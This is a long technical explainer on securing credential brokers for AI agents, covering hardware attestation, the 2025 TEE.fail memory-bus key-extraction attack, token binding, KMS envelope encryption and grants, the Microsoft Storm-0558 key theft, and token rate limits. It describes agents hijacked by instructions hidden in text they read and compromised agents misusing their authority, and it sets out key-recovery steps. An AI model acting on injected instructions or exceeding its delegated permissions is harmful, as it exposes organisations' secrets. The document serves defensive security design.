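A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component, usually a separate chip, that records which software a machine loaded as it started. Before each program runs, the program before it sends the TPM a hash of the next one. The TPM doesn't store these hashes in a list. It combines each with the value it already holds:

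new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software that loads later can add to this record but can't remove an entry, because the final value depends on every entry before it. The TPM signs that value with a key that stays inside the TPM. The signature shows how the machine started, but not what an intruder has done since. A TPM also doesn't protect the memory of running programs.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects memory. AMD's version, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), encrypts a virtual machine's entire memory with a key unavailable to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A small separate processor on the same chip hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report containing that hash, called the measurement. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture.

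The recipient of the report verifies the signature using AMD's certificates and checks that the measurement is on its list of approved software. It also needs to know that the report is new. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the recipient first sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and then rejects any report that doesn't include it, such as an old one.

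Asad and colleagues, who work at Confidential.ai, write that this arrangement still requires trust in AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key handling, in the company that houses the machine, and in the program inside the virtual machine. They also report that researchers chained firmware flaws in the first generation of these chips to extract the secret from which the signing keys derive, which made it possible to forge attestation reports.

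The checks above let a broker verify an agent, but a broker can also use attestation to prove itself to a key management service (KMS), a separate service that uses encryption keys on request without releasing them. The broker's stored secrets are encrypted, and the broker needs the KMS to decrypt the key that unlocks them (an arrangement called envelope encryption). The exchange works like this:

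1. The broker starts inside a TEE and generates a key pair there.
2. The KMS sends a nonce, and the broker obtains a signed report that contains the nonce, the broker's measurement and a hash of its public key.
3. The KMS checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement.
4. If all are correct, the KMS decrypts the requested key, encrypts it again with the broker's public key and returns it. Only the code inside that TEE holds the private key needed to read it.

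A thief who had the broker's KMS login and a copy of its disk would still fail at the third step, and so would an administrator who had installed a modified broker. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the approved broker would pass, because the measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at startup. Porat made an unmodified Conjur server run his code, and attestation at startup would have approved that server.

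Hardware attestation adds little delay at this scale. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, puts one exchange at 200 milliseconds or more. If the 400 agents attested themselves for every token instead of once an hour, each would wait a total of about 1.2 seconds an hour. A thief who copied an agent's identity document could then no longer use it for the rest of the hour.

### The physical attacks of 2025

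In 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the processor:

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of the equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation for Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
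| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of its developers work. TEE.fail is the most serious because it works on DDR5, the memory current servers use. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. Its developers built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

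The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can tell that the two values match without decrypting them.

That is enough to recover a signing key. Each time Intel's attestation software signs something, it picks a secret one-time number, *k*. To do arithmetic with *k*, it first fills a table with known values, then reads entries from the table according to successive pieces of *k*. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the software wrote it, then matched later reads to those entries, which gave them *k* piece by piece. In the standard formula for this type of signature (ECDSA), *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* make up the signature, and *n* is a public constant. The private key *d* follows at once:

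d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The researchers needed only one signature to recover the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for unprotected software running on any computer.

The attacker needs physical access to one suitable machine to fit the interposer, and control of its operating system. The interposer can watch only one memory channel, so the researchers changed the system's kernel to place the data they wanted there. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also lists a compromised kernel as a requirement. Attackers who own the machine can meet these requirements themselves, but in someone else's data centre they would need help from a member of staff. KU Leuven names maintenance workers as one possible route and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

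An attacker could extract a key from their own Intel server at home, use it to forge a report with the approved broker's measurement, and send the report to the KMS. Guards at the broker's data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the key doesn't have to come from the broker's machine. The attacker would still need the broker's login for the KMS and a copy of the encrypted secrets.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a similar weakness. Secret gives all its validating machines the same master key, which they keep inside Intel's protected environment. The researchers extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge an attestation report. This exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

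On AMD chips, TEE.fail instead recovered signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from hypervisors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they pass through main memory, but it doesn't extend that claim to AMD's. The demonstrated danger to a broker on AMD hardware is therefore that someone with physical access to the machine could steal the broker's own keys.

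Neither AMD nor Intel plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) excludes physical attacks from what its product protects against, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does the same. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products should withstand. His objection is strongest for customers who use a TEE because they distrust the company that houses the machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design treats a cloud company as untrusted when it runs the hypervisor but trusted when it houses the hardware.

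A more practical defence is to check which machine produced the report. Every such processor has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs the identifiers of the machines it controls, and whoever checks a report also checks for that signature. A report forged with a stolen key fails because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the machine it came from. His prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware. Sakurai works for a confidential-computing company, and his design assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines. For a broker on a few servers, the KMS could instead keep a list of approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues also suggest.

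*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that the machine's host be a party with no reason to cheat, and names large cloud companies as natural candidates. With such a host and a list of approved processors, hardware attestation remains useful against remote intruders and thieves with copied disks, but it is weak evidence if the person presenting it could have opened the machine.

### Tying a token to the agent's key

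Even if a broker identifies an agent correctly, the token it issues may later leak or be stolen. DPoP, which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, is meant to address this by tying the token to a key pair that the agent generates. Such a token is called sender-constrained.

For every call, the agent writes a short statement called a proof and signs it with its private key. The proof contains:

- the type of request, such as "read" or "send"
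- the address the agent is calling
- the time
- a random identifier that the agent uses only once
- a hash of the token

The outside service verifies the signature and checks that the signing key is the one tied to the token. It then checks that the proof matches the request's type and address, rejects the proof if it's too old, and can keep a list of recent proof identifiers to reject repeats. A thief who finds both a token and a proof in a log file can use the proof only briefly, for the same type of request to the same address.

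A DPoP proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing a message in transit.

A thief who takes both the token and the private key can sign new proofs on any machine until the token expires. A key held in a security chip is harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the agent can still use the chip to sign proofs. The intruder can also prepare future-dated proofs and use them elsewhere later, unless the outside service requires each proof to include a fresh number it chose.

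DPoP also depends on the identity check that comes before it. Someone who steals the agent's identity certificate and its private key can generate a new DPoP key pair, request a token in the agent's name, and sign valid proofs for it. These requests would look legitimate to both the broker and the outside service.

### Dantuluri and Sundi's broker

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests how much protection identity-bound tokens give when an attacker controls all of the language model's output. The paper's broker ties each token to the SPIFFE-style identity of one agent. If that agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token that can only narrow the permissions. The broker also checks every tool call itself, without asking the model whether the call is acceptable.

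The researchers compared the broker with a simple system in which all agents share one powerful token and the model decides what to do. They tested both against four attacks: misuse of an agent's authority, theft of a token, an attempt to gain wider permissions, and a compromised helper agent. The broker blocked all four attacks, which all succeeded against the simple system. The comparison proves little, because the researchers built the simple system themselves and gave it none of the relevant defences.

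It resembles how some real tools behave. The researchers ran the scenario on LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three limits an agent's permissions by default.

The broker resisted all 11 attacks on its design, including forging a token, removing a token's limits, tying a stolen token to another agent, and using a token after it had expired or after the broker had revoked the token it came from. In a separate test, the broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Even a poor design would reject almost all random tokens, because a valid token needs a signature made with a secret key. The test is better at finding programming errors, such as one that lets a malformed token skip a check, and it found none.

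The researchers then measured how much a compromised helper agent could do in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared token, it could take all 8,100. With the broker, it could take only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. That average depends on the size of the tasks in the scenarios, so if an organisation assigned tasks of 500 actions, a compromised agent could take 500. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasise the size of the reduction less than the finding that the number of available actions doesn't increase as the organisation grows.

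The most useful result for attestation is that a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The researchers expected this because their design assumes that the identity check is sound. They conclude that tying a token to its holder is only as strong as the attestation of that holder. The experiment gives no evidence about how often attestation fails.

The broker is an unreleased demonstration of about 160 lines of Python, tested in a synthetic environment with no live model. Its two developers work for VotalAI, which sells a security product for AI agents, but the results don't come from that product. Each decision took 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, not counting network time or any real identity check.

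Their claim to have blocked misuse of an agent's authority also needs a caveat. They define this attack as follows: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A broker that checks permissions can stop such misuse only when it falls outside the delegated task. If the task is to send email to customers, an attacker who steers the agent can still send them a fraudulent message.

### Why attestation can't detect a hijacked agent

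The same limit applies to every form of attestation, and the argument for it is short:

1. Attestation shows which code a process runs and where.
2. An attacker who hijacks an agent through text that it reads doesn't change its code or its location.
3. A hijacked agent and a sound one therefore produce the same evidence.
4. A check that receives the same evidence for both can't tell them apart.

Asad and colleagues write that a measurement is "identity, not behavior". In *AI Identity* (2026), Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung make the same point about SPIFFE, which proves that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but can't show what that process will do next.

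Attestation could also measure the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools, which would reveal an attacker's edits to either. It would not detect an instruction hidden in an email, because the email arrives after the measurement. Measuring every text the agent reads wouldn't help either, because each new task brings new text and the organisation would have no list of approved values for comparison.

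One exception to the second step is when a hijacked agent downloads and starts another program. If the organisation checks program files, the new program may fail to get its own identity because its hash is different. A check on only the container or the user account would accept both programs.

Sharma proposes going further by having software inside a TEE block any output from the agent's model that doesn't match a list of permitted actions. He has checked the design in a mathematical model but not on real hardware. He concedes that a permitted action with a harmful purpose would go through and leave a clean record. To detect such an action, the broker needs evidence about behaviour, such as how the request compares with the agent's usual ones.

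Attestation still reduces what a hijacked agent can reach, because it gives each agent a separate identity. Survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggest that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent use shared API keys for them. If the 400 agents in the example shared one key to the broker, its policy couldn't distinguish between them and would have to let each one use all 20,000 stored secrets. If each agent had its own identity and the secrets were divided evenly, a hijacked agent could use only 50, or 0.25 per cent. At the usual six requests an hour, it could use all 50 in under eight and a half hours.

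Separate identities also make the broker's log useful after an attack. Investigators can see which agent requested each token, and the organisation can cut off that agent while the other 399 keep working. With a shared key, it would have to stop all 400. The log doesn't show who wrote the text that steered the agent. An intruder who controlled the whole machine could have used any of its 20 identities, so investigators should treat all 20 as suspect.

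## Key protection: who can decrypt the secrets and sign the tokens

An attacker who can't impersonate an agent may instead target the broker's decryption and signing keys. A decryption key lets its holder read the existing secrets in the broker's encrypted store. A signing key produces the digital signatures that other systems use to recognise genuine tokens, approvals and identity documents, so an attacker who has one can forge new credentials.

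A broker may depend on several signing keys. In Hartman's design, the identity server signs the agents' certificates and the decision service signs approvals. Some stored secrets are signing keys too. GitHub, for example, gives each registered application a private key to sign its requests for tokens.

An attacker can steal a key by copying it, and the copy then works on any computer. An attacker can also misuse the key in place by getting the system that holds it to decrypt or sign something.

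| | The attacker steals the key | The attacker misuses the key in place |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Can read any copy of the store, anywhere, with no record | Can read records while access lasts, and the system can log each one |
| Signing key | Can forge tokens anywhere until services stop accepting the key | Can get tokens signed while access lasts, and the system can log each signature |

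A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates keys, keeps them inside and uses them on request. A key management service (KMS) usually has HSMs behind it. Both make keys hard to steal because no ordinary request returns them.

Hardware security modules (HSMs) don't prevent misuse by themselves. An HSM will decrypt or sign for any caller with a valid login, and an intruder in the issuing service can use that service's login. When the HSM signs a token, it often receives only the token's hash, so it can't distinguish an ordinary token from one that grants access to every account. Requiring attestation first doesn't stop an intruder inside the approved software.

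### Envelope encryption, one record at a time

In the second part of his series (August 2026, revised in October), Posta explains how a broker can encrypt its store. He describes his own company's version of agentgateway and reports no tests or measurements to support his claims. In this product, a gateway handles the agents' calls, and a separate program, the controller, acts as the issuing service. The controller decrypts each stored secret and passes it to the gateway, which sends it to the outside service.

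The controller uses envelope encryption, which means that one key encrypts the data and another key encrypts the first. Suppose it has to store a GitHub token for a user named Alice:

1. It generates a random 32-byte data key for this record alone.
2. It encrypts the token with the data key.
3. It encrypts the data key with the key-encryption key, or asks a KMS to do so. This step is called wrapping.
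4. It stores the encrypted token beside the wrapped data key.

encrypted token = Enc(data key, token, context)

wrapped data key = Enc(key-encryption key, data key, context)

The controller unwraps the data key, then uses it to decrypt the token. It generates a new data key every time it writes a record, so a leaked data key exposes only one version of one secret.

The two layers let the organisation keep the key-encryption key in a separate service that never receives a token. They also make that key easy to replace. In the 400-agent organisation, the broker would have to rewrap 20,000 data keys of 32 bytes each, or 640 kilobytes in total, and could leave the encrypted secrets unchanged.

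The "context" in both formulas is non-secret information that must be the same at decryption as at encryption. The encryption method, AES-256-GCM, uses the context to compute a tag, which it checks before returning any data. Posta's context for the wrapped key includes the owner, which is a keyed hash of the user's identifier in the company's login system, and the resource, which is the address of the outside service.

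The context protects against someone who can change the database but has no keys. Such an attacker might copy Bob's encrypted token into Alice's record so that Alice's agent would act as Bob. When the controller tries to decrypt that record for Alice, it supplies her owner value, which doesn't match Bob's token, so the check fails. This works only if the controller derives the owner from the request, because an attacker who can move the token can also change an owner field stored beside it.

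One drawback is that if the login system changes Alice's identifier, her records no longer decrypt, and she has to authorise each service again.

### Three arrangements for the key-encryption key

The context doesn't stop an intruder in the controller, who can look up the right values for every record. Posta therefore compares three arrangements by how much of the store such an intruder can read.

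The simplest arrangement keeps the key-encryption key in a Kubernetes secret, a record where Kubernetes stores passwords and keys for the programs it runs. The controller reads the key at startup and does all the encryption itself. A thief with only a copy of the database can't read the secrets in it, but an intruder in the controller can read all 20,000. An administrator of the Kubernetes cluster, or someone with a backup of Kubernetes' data, can also read them if they have the database.

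An intruder who copies the key and the database can decrypt everything elsewhere. No log records these decryptions, and the organisation can't take back a copied key. Posta writes that nobody should use this arrangement in production "under any circumstances", yet his sample configuration marks it as the default.

Keeping the key-encryption key in Amazon's KMS is safer. The controller sends the KMS each wrapped data key with its context and gets the plain data key back. The KMS logs the call and the context, and an administrator can withdraw the controller's permission at any time.

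An intruder in the controller can still read the whole store, because the controller has standing permission to decrypt every record. Posta says that the intruder can call the KMS in a loop until the whole table is decrypted. He also says the KMS stops a compromised controller from decrypting "silently, in bulk, and offline", but he is wrong about "in bulk", because the loop does exactly that. At 100 calls a second, a rate chosen for illustration, decrypting 20,000 records would take 200 seconds. A cap on decryption would slow this down.

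Withdrawing the permission stops further decryption, but the intruder keeps every secret already decrypted. The organisation must replace those secrets at the outside services, and the KMS log shows which ones they are. With a Kubernetes secret, it would have to replace all 20,000 because it couldn't tell which ones the intruder had read. Posta considers the KMS arrangement good enough for organisations that can accept detecting a theft and stopping it partway.

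His strictest arrangement removes the standing permission. It uses KMS grants, which are permissions that a program creates while the system is running, for a named recipient and for chosen operations and context. A separate service creates one grant for each decryption. Posta calls this service a broker, but "grant service" avoids confusion with the system as a whole. A request for Alice's GitHub token goes like this:

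1. Alice's agent calls the gateway with a token from the company's login system that identifies Alice.
2. The gateway signs a statement that names GitHub and contains a hash of Alice's identifier. The statement works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
3. The controller receives both, finds Alice's encrypted record and asks the grant service for permission to open it.
4. The grant service verifies Alice's token and the gateway's statement, applies its policy, and calculates the owner value from Alice's token.
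5. If everything is in order, it creates a grant that lets the controller decrypt only data with that owner and resource in its context.
6. The controller uses the grant to unwrap the data key, decrypts the GitHub token and returns it to the gateway.
7. The grant service retires the grant.

A compromised controller can't create grants because it can't forge the gateway's signature, even if it has collected users' login tokens. The grant service has no database and no permission to decrypt, so an intruder there can't read records.

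| Arrangement | What a compromised controller can read | Record of decryption | Can the organisation withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a Kubernetes secret | The whole store, on any machine | None | No |
| Key in a KMS, standing permission | The whole store, while access lasts | Every call, in the KMS log | Yes, for records not yet opened |
| Key in a KMS, one-off grants | The secrets that current requests use | Every call, in the KMS log | Yes, for records not yet opened |

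Posta concludes that in this arrangement a compromised controller "can't mass decrypt, period". This is true of an intruder in a hurry but too strong for one who waits, because the controller still handles each secret that a genuine request needs. If the 2,400 requests an hour each used one of the 20,000 secrets at random, the number of different secrets an intruder would see after *n* requests is about

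20,000 × (1 − e^(−n/20,000)).

That comes to about 2,260 secrets in the first hour and 18,900 in a day. Real agents use some secrets far more often than others, so the true figures would be lower, and secrets that no agent uses would stay encrypted. Unlike looping through the table, waiting for requests also leaves the KMS log looking normal, because each decryption belongs to a genuine request.

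### Why a fixed policy can't name the right user

Amazon's KMS can check a record's encryption context without grants. An administrator could write a policy that lets the controller decrypt a record only if the owner field in that context has a certain value, which seems simpler than building a grant service.

The administrator has to write the owner value in advance, but the right value depends on which user is behind each request, and the KMS can't identify that user. It authenticates the controller, which makes the same kind of call for Alice as for Bob and fills in the owner itself. A separate rule for each user wouldn't help, because the controller would need permission under all of them and, if compromised, could use them one after another.

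The grant service's own permission has the same gap. According to Posta, a fixed policy can restrict the service to creating decryption-only grants for the controller, with a condition on the context. The policy can't specify the owner in that condition, so the grant service has to verify the user each time.

The blog Barking Iguana supports the choice of grants. It compares the ways to control access to a KMS key on five criteria, including whether a permission can last for a single task and apply only to a given context. Grants meet all five, while key policies and identity policies meet none.

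Grants don't guarantee this protection, however. According to AWS's documentation, its agent service Policy in AgentCore creates two grants when a customer sets up a policy engine. A grant that a service receives at setup and keeps is much closer to a standing permission than to Posta's one-off grants.

Posta says Vault has a similar problem, because its per-user policies help only when the user logs in to Vault, and here the controller logs in for everyone. As a partial solution, Vault can now accept a token that names both the user and the agent. HashiCorp says Vault then allows only what the user's permissions, the agent's maximum permissions and the token's limits all allow. HashiCorp's *Agentic IAM with Vault* describes agents that log in with these tokens themselves. If a controller forwarded the tokens instead, Vault could apply a different limit to each user, but a compromised controller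 could reuse the tokens it had received until they expired. Posta's single-use statement from the gateway is meant to prevent this reuse. He has announced a version of his design for Vault and OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault.

### What one-off grants leave exposed

An attacker who controls both the grant service and the controller can create a grant for any owner. As Posta acknowledges, this returns the organisation to the standing-permission arrangement, in which the KMS still logs each call and keeps the key-encryption key.

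Posta gives the two services separate identities and deployments, but if both run in one Kubernetes cluster, its administrator can probably control both. Running the grant service in another cluster, under different administrators, would make taking over both harder.

A compromised gateway would expose more than Posta suggests. He accepts that the gateway must see the secret needed for the current request, but it also receives Alice's login token and signs the statements that the grant service trusts. An intruder in the gateway could sign a statement for Slack when Alice's agent had asked only for GitHub, and the grant service would refuse only if its policy ruled out Slack. The intruder could therefore reach other secrets of any user whose agent was active.

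The design also requires a user behind every request, but the 400 agents in the worked example run around the clock, and many would have no user logged in at night. The organisation could instead make the agent's workload identity the owner, but the grant service would then have to check that identity rather than a user's token.

Posta wrote a separate post about when KMS grants stop scaling and the variant he would use instead. One limit, according to Amazon's documentation, is 50,000 grants per key. At 40 requests a minute, an organisation that retired its grants promptly would have only a few dozen at a time. If retirement failed unnoticed, the organisation would reach the limit in about 21 hours, and the controller could not decrypt anything until someone removed old grants.

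AWS's *Using a grant token* says a new grant typically takes less than a few seconds to spread through Amazon's systems but can take several minutes. A grant token lets the recipient use the grant immediately, and Posta's grant service passes one to the controller. Retiring a grant can also take time to take effect, but this matters little because each grant covers only a record the controller has already opened.

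Posta also lists as drawbacks longer delays, more code and another component to secure. He gives no figures, so an organisation would have to measure its own delay.

### Replacing keys on a schedule

Key rotation means replacing a key regularly so that a stolen copy eventually becomes useless. For a signing key it takes four steps:

1. The organisation generates a new key pair and gives the public key to every service that checks its tokens.
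2. It starts signing with the new private key.
3. It waits until the last token signed with the old key has expired, which takes 5 minutes in the worked example.
4. It removes the old public key from the list of keys that services accept.

Only the last step stops a thief who has the old key, because until then services continue to accept whatever the thief signs with it, even if the organisation has stopped using it. Short token lifetimes don't help, because the thief chooses each forged token's expiry time and can always sign another. After a known theft, the organisation should take the last step without waiting. About 200 genuine tokens would fail, and the agents would have to request new ones.

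Rotating a key-encryption key protects only the records that the broker writes or rewraps afterwards. A thief who has the old key and an old copy of the database can still read that copy, so the only remedy is to replace the stored secrets at the outside services.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a group of spies read US government email with the help of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired in 2021. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to the Chinese state. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

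In May and June 2023 the group signed its own login tokens with the stolen key and used them to open mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and enterprise public keys in one list, but it hadn't adequately updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, therefore accepted a token for a State Department mailbox even though the token was signed with a consumer key. Because of this flaw, the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account. It could also have opened other Microsoft and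 third-party applications, although Microsoft found no sign that the group had tried.

The 2016 key was still valid in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after the manual process caused a major outage. It replaced its enterprise keys automatically. Microsoft had no alert to warn staff that an active key was getting old. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Continued rotation or an alert about old keys would have made the key useless by 2023, and a correct check of the key type would have kept the group out of enterprise mailboxes.

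Microsoft learned of the attack on 16 June from the State Department, which had noticed unusual access in a mailbox log the day before. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or tokens, or had broken into a device. It didn't discover until 26 June that someone outside the company was signing tokens with its key. After Microsoft retired the key, no genuine system signed with it, so any new signature had to come from the attackers and Microsoft could use those signatures to trace them.

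### What remained unexplained and what Microsoft changed

Neither Microsoft nor the Cyber Safety Review Board could establish how the group obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, which ranged from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to find faults, when a signing system crashed in 2021. The group had then probably taken the dump through an engineer's account it had compromised.

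Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions. It also had no logs that could show when or how the key had left. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that staff had moved key material out of the secure signing system by mistake. In April 2025, Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, still referred to methods "that we suspect the actor used" (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025).

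If that hypothesis is right, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in the signing program's memory. The Board recommends HSMs or similar isolated storage but concedes that traditional HSMs may not be able to handle the largest systems.

Microsoft fixed the flawed check and replaced its other signing keys by early July 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had moved its token-signing keys to HSMs and to a protected part of Windows, with automatic rotation. By April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. In a summary of its November 2025 report, Microsoft says it had moved about 95 per cent of the machines that sign enterprise tokens, and rates the work on signing keys as "significant progress", a grade below "nearing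 completion".

It's unclear whether Microsoft has finished since. The summary page of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three goals of its security programme have reached their target but doesn't name them. Microsoft's announcement of the report, *Securing our future* (2026), gives figures for many other measures but not for signing keys. All these figures come from Microsoft. The changes address key theft, but an intruder who took over the signing service could still use an HSM to sign a token.

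### Forged tokens never pass through the issuer

When a broker issues a token, it checks the request against policy, counts it towards any limit, signs the token and writes a log entry. A thief who has the signing key can sign tokens on another computer. The broker receives no request, so it doesn't check policy, apply limits or log the token.

Suppose the 400-agent organisation's broker signs its own tokens, and a thief with the key forges 1,000 an hour. The broker would still count 2,400 tokens an hour, but the services that accept them would receive 3,400. The organisation could detect the difference only by comparing the tokens used with the tokens issued.

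How visible a theft is depends on which key the thief has:

| Stolen signing key | What the thief can forge | Where the forgery leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| The identity server's | A certificate for any agent | The broker's log, as ordinary requests from that agent |
| The decision service's | Approvals | The issuing service's log, as tokens with no matching decision |
| The key that signs issued tokens | Tokens with any permission and lifetime | Only where someone uses the tokens |
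| An application's key for GitHub | Requests for GitHub tokens | Only at GitHub |

Tying tokens to the agent's own key with DPoP doesn't prevent forgery, because a forger can write their own public key into the token and use the matching private key to produce valid proofs.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a more direct check, called stateful tokens. The issuer records each token it creates in a database and accepts only tokens recorded there. Google told the Board that it had rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible. In the proxy model, a broker can do the same with its session tokens because it both issues and checks them, and a forged token would fail on first use.

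In the issuing model, the outside service checks the token and can't access the broker's database. The Board notes that stateful tokens don't work for third-party services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, and the same is true of a broker's outside services. The broker can still limit the damage from a stolen key by using a separate signing key for each service. If it served 20 services, a thief with one key could forge tokens for only one of them.

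The Board also describes providers that put a hidden mark in every token they create, so that a token without the mark can be recognized as a forgery. It warns that attackers may notice the mark and copy it. The mark helps only if the service checking the token knows to look for it, and most outside services would not.

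## Rate limits: capping how many tokens can be issued

An issuance limit caps how many tokens the broker creates in a given time. It can slow down a hijacked agent, which has to request tokens from the broker, but not a thief who forges them.

An issuance limit differs from a limit on calls to the outside service. At 10 calls a second, an agent can make 3,000 calls with one token that lasts 5 minutes, but the broker counts only the one token it issued. In the issuing model, only the outside service can limit those calls. An issuance limit therefore does little to restrict what an attacker does with one token, but it does restrict how many accounts, repositories and databases the attacker can reach.

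Hartman specifies no issuance limit. His draft limits how often each agent may ask for approval and requires a pause after several approvals in a row, but he lists both as remedies for fatigue among human approvers. Low-risk requests are approved automatically, which Hartman gives as taking under 10 milliseconds. An agent that sent such requests one after another could get 100 approvals a second. In the 400-agent organisation, a hijacked agent with access to 50 stored secrets could get approval for all of them within half a second, although creating the tokens would take longer.

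### What to count

The choice of unit matters because an attacker can keep one count low while raising another:

| What the broker counts | What the limit restricts | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, including refused ones | Load on the broker, and guesses about what policy allows | Ask only for things that policy allows |
| Tokens issued | How fast an attacker collects tokens | Ask for one token with wide permissions |
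| Tokens live at once | How many working tokens an attacker holds at any moment | Ask for shorter lifetimes |
| Distinct resources, such as secrets or repositories | How much of the store an attacker reaches | Stay with a few valuable resources |
| Breadth of permission | Tokens that open everything | Ask for many narrow tokens |

A cap on live tokens still lets an agent obtain more tokens per hour if each one expires sooner. With a cap of 5, an agent can obtain 60 tokens an hour if each lasts 5 minutes, but 300 if each lasts 60 seconds. In Hartman's draft the agent proposes the lifetime, so it could try to obtain more tokens by proposing a shorter one.

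The broker can limit breadth by counting a broader token as several tokens against the rate limit. A GitHub token for 30 repositories might count as 30. The broker then needs a record of what each permission covers at each outside service, which takes work to set up and keep current.

Counting distinct resources comes closest to measuring damage, since a hundred tokens for one calendar expose far less than a hundred tokens for a hundred databases. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates so that browsers can verify them, chose its unit for similar reasons. It limits certificates per registered domain, such as example.com, because domains are scarce and cost money, while anyone can open another account for free (Frank, 2025, *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*). For a broker, the scarce unit is the stored secret, because an agent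 can't create more secrets.

### The token bucket

Most of the limits in this section use an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are counting units, unrelated to the tokens the broker issues, so they are called credits here for clarity. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to *b* credits and refills at *r* credits an hour. Issuing a token uses one credit, and the broker refuses requests when the bucket is empty.

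An agent can start with at most *b* credits and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*, so

tokens issued in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*.

Suppose the 400-agent organisation sets *b* = 5 and *r* = 12 an hour. One hijacked agent can then obtain at most 5 + 12 = 17 tokens in an hour, or 293 in a day. An ordinary agent requests 6 an hour, so the limit allows about double the usual pace plus a small burst.

A plain limit of 17 per clock hour would be looser, because an agent could take 17 tokens just before the hour and 17 more just after it. Long windows are also hard on honest users. Frank reports that Let's Encrypt's subscribers could use up a week's allowance in moments by repeating one request, and then have to wait days for the next certificate.

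In 2023 Let's Encrypt's engineers began to design a replacement based on the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA), which has the same effect as a token bucket and stores only one time per limit. This is when the next token would be due if the agent kept to the steady rate. At 12 tokens an hour, tokens are due 5 minutes apart, and a capacity of 5 lets an agent run up to 20 minutes ahead of schedule. If an agent that has been idle requests six tokens at noon, the broker grants the first and sets the due time to 12:05. Granting four more moves the due time to 12:25. The sixth request is 25 minutes early, so the broker refuses it and tells the agent to try again at 12:05.

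These checks add little overhead. Frank puts Let's Encrypt's output at over 340,000 certificates an hour, about 140 times the example broker's 2,400 tokens. Let's Encrypt's new system has stored more than 30 million of these times at once with no noticeable delay.

### Limits for one agent, one owner and the whole fleet

A per-agent limit does little against an attacker who controls many agents. An attacker who hijacked all 400, perhaps through a document that every agent reads, could obtain 400 × 17 = 6,800 tokens in the first hour, compared with the normal 2,400. If policy gave each agent its own 50 secrets, the attacker could use all 20,000 in 3 hours and 45 minutes.

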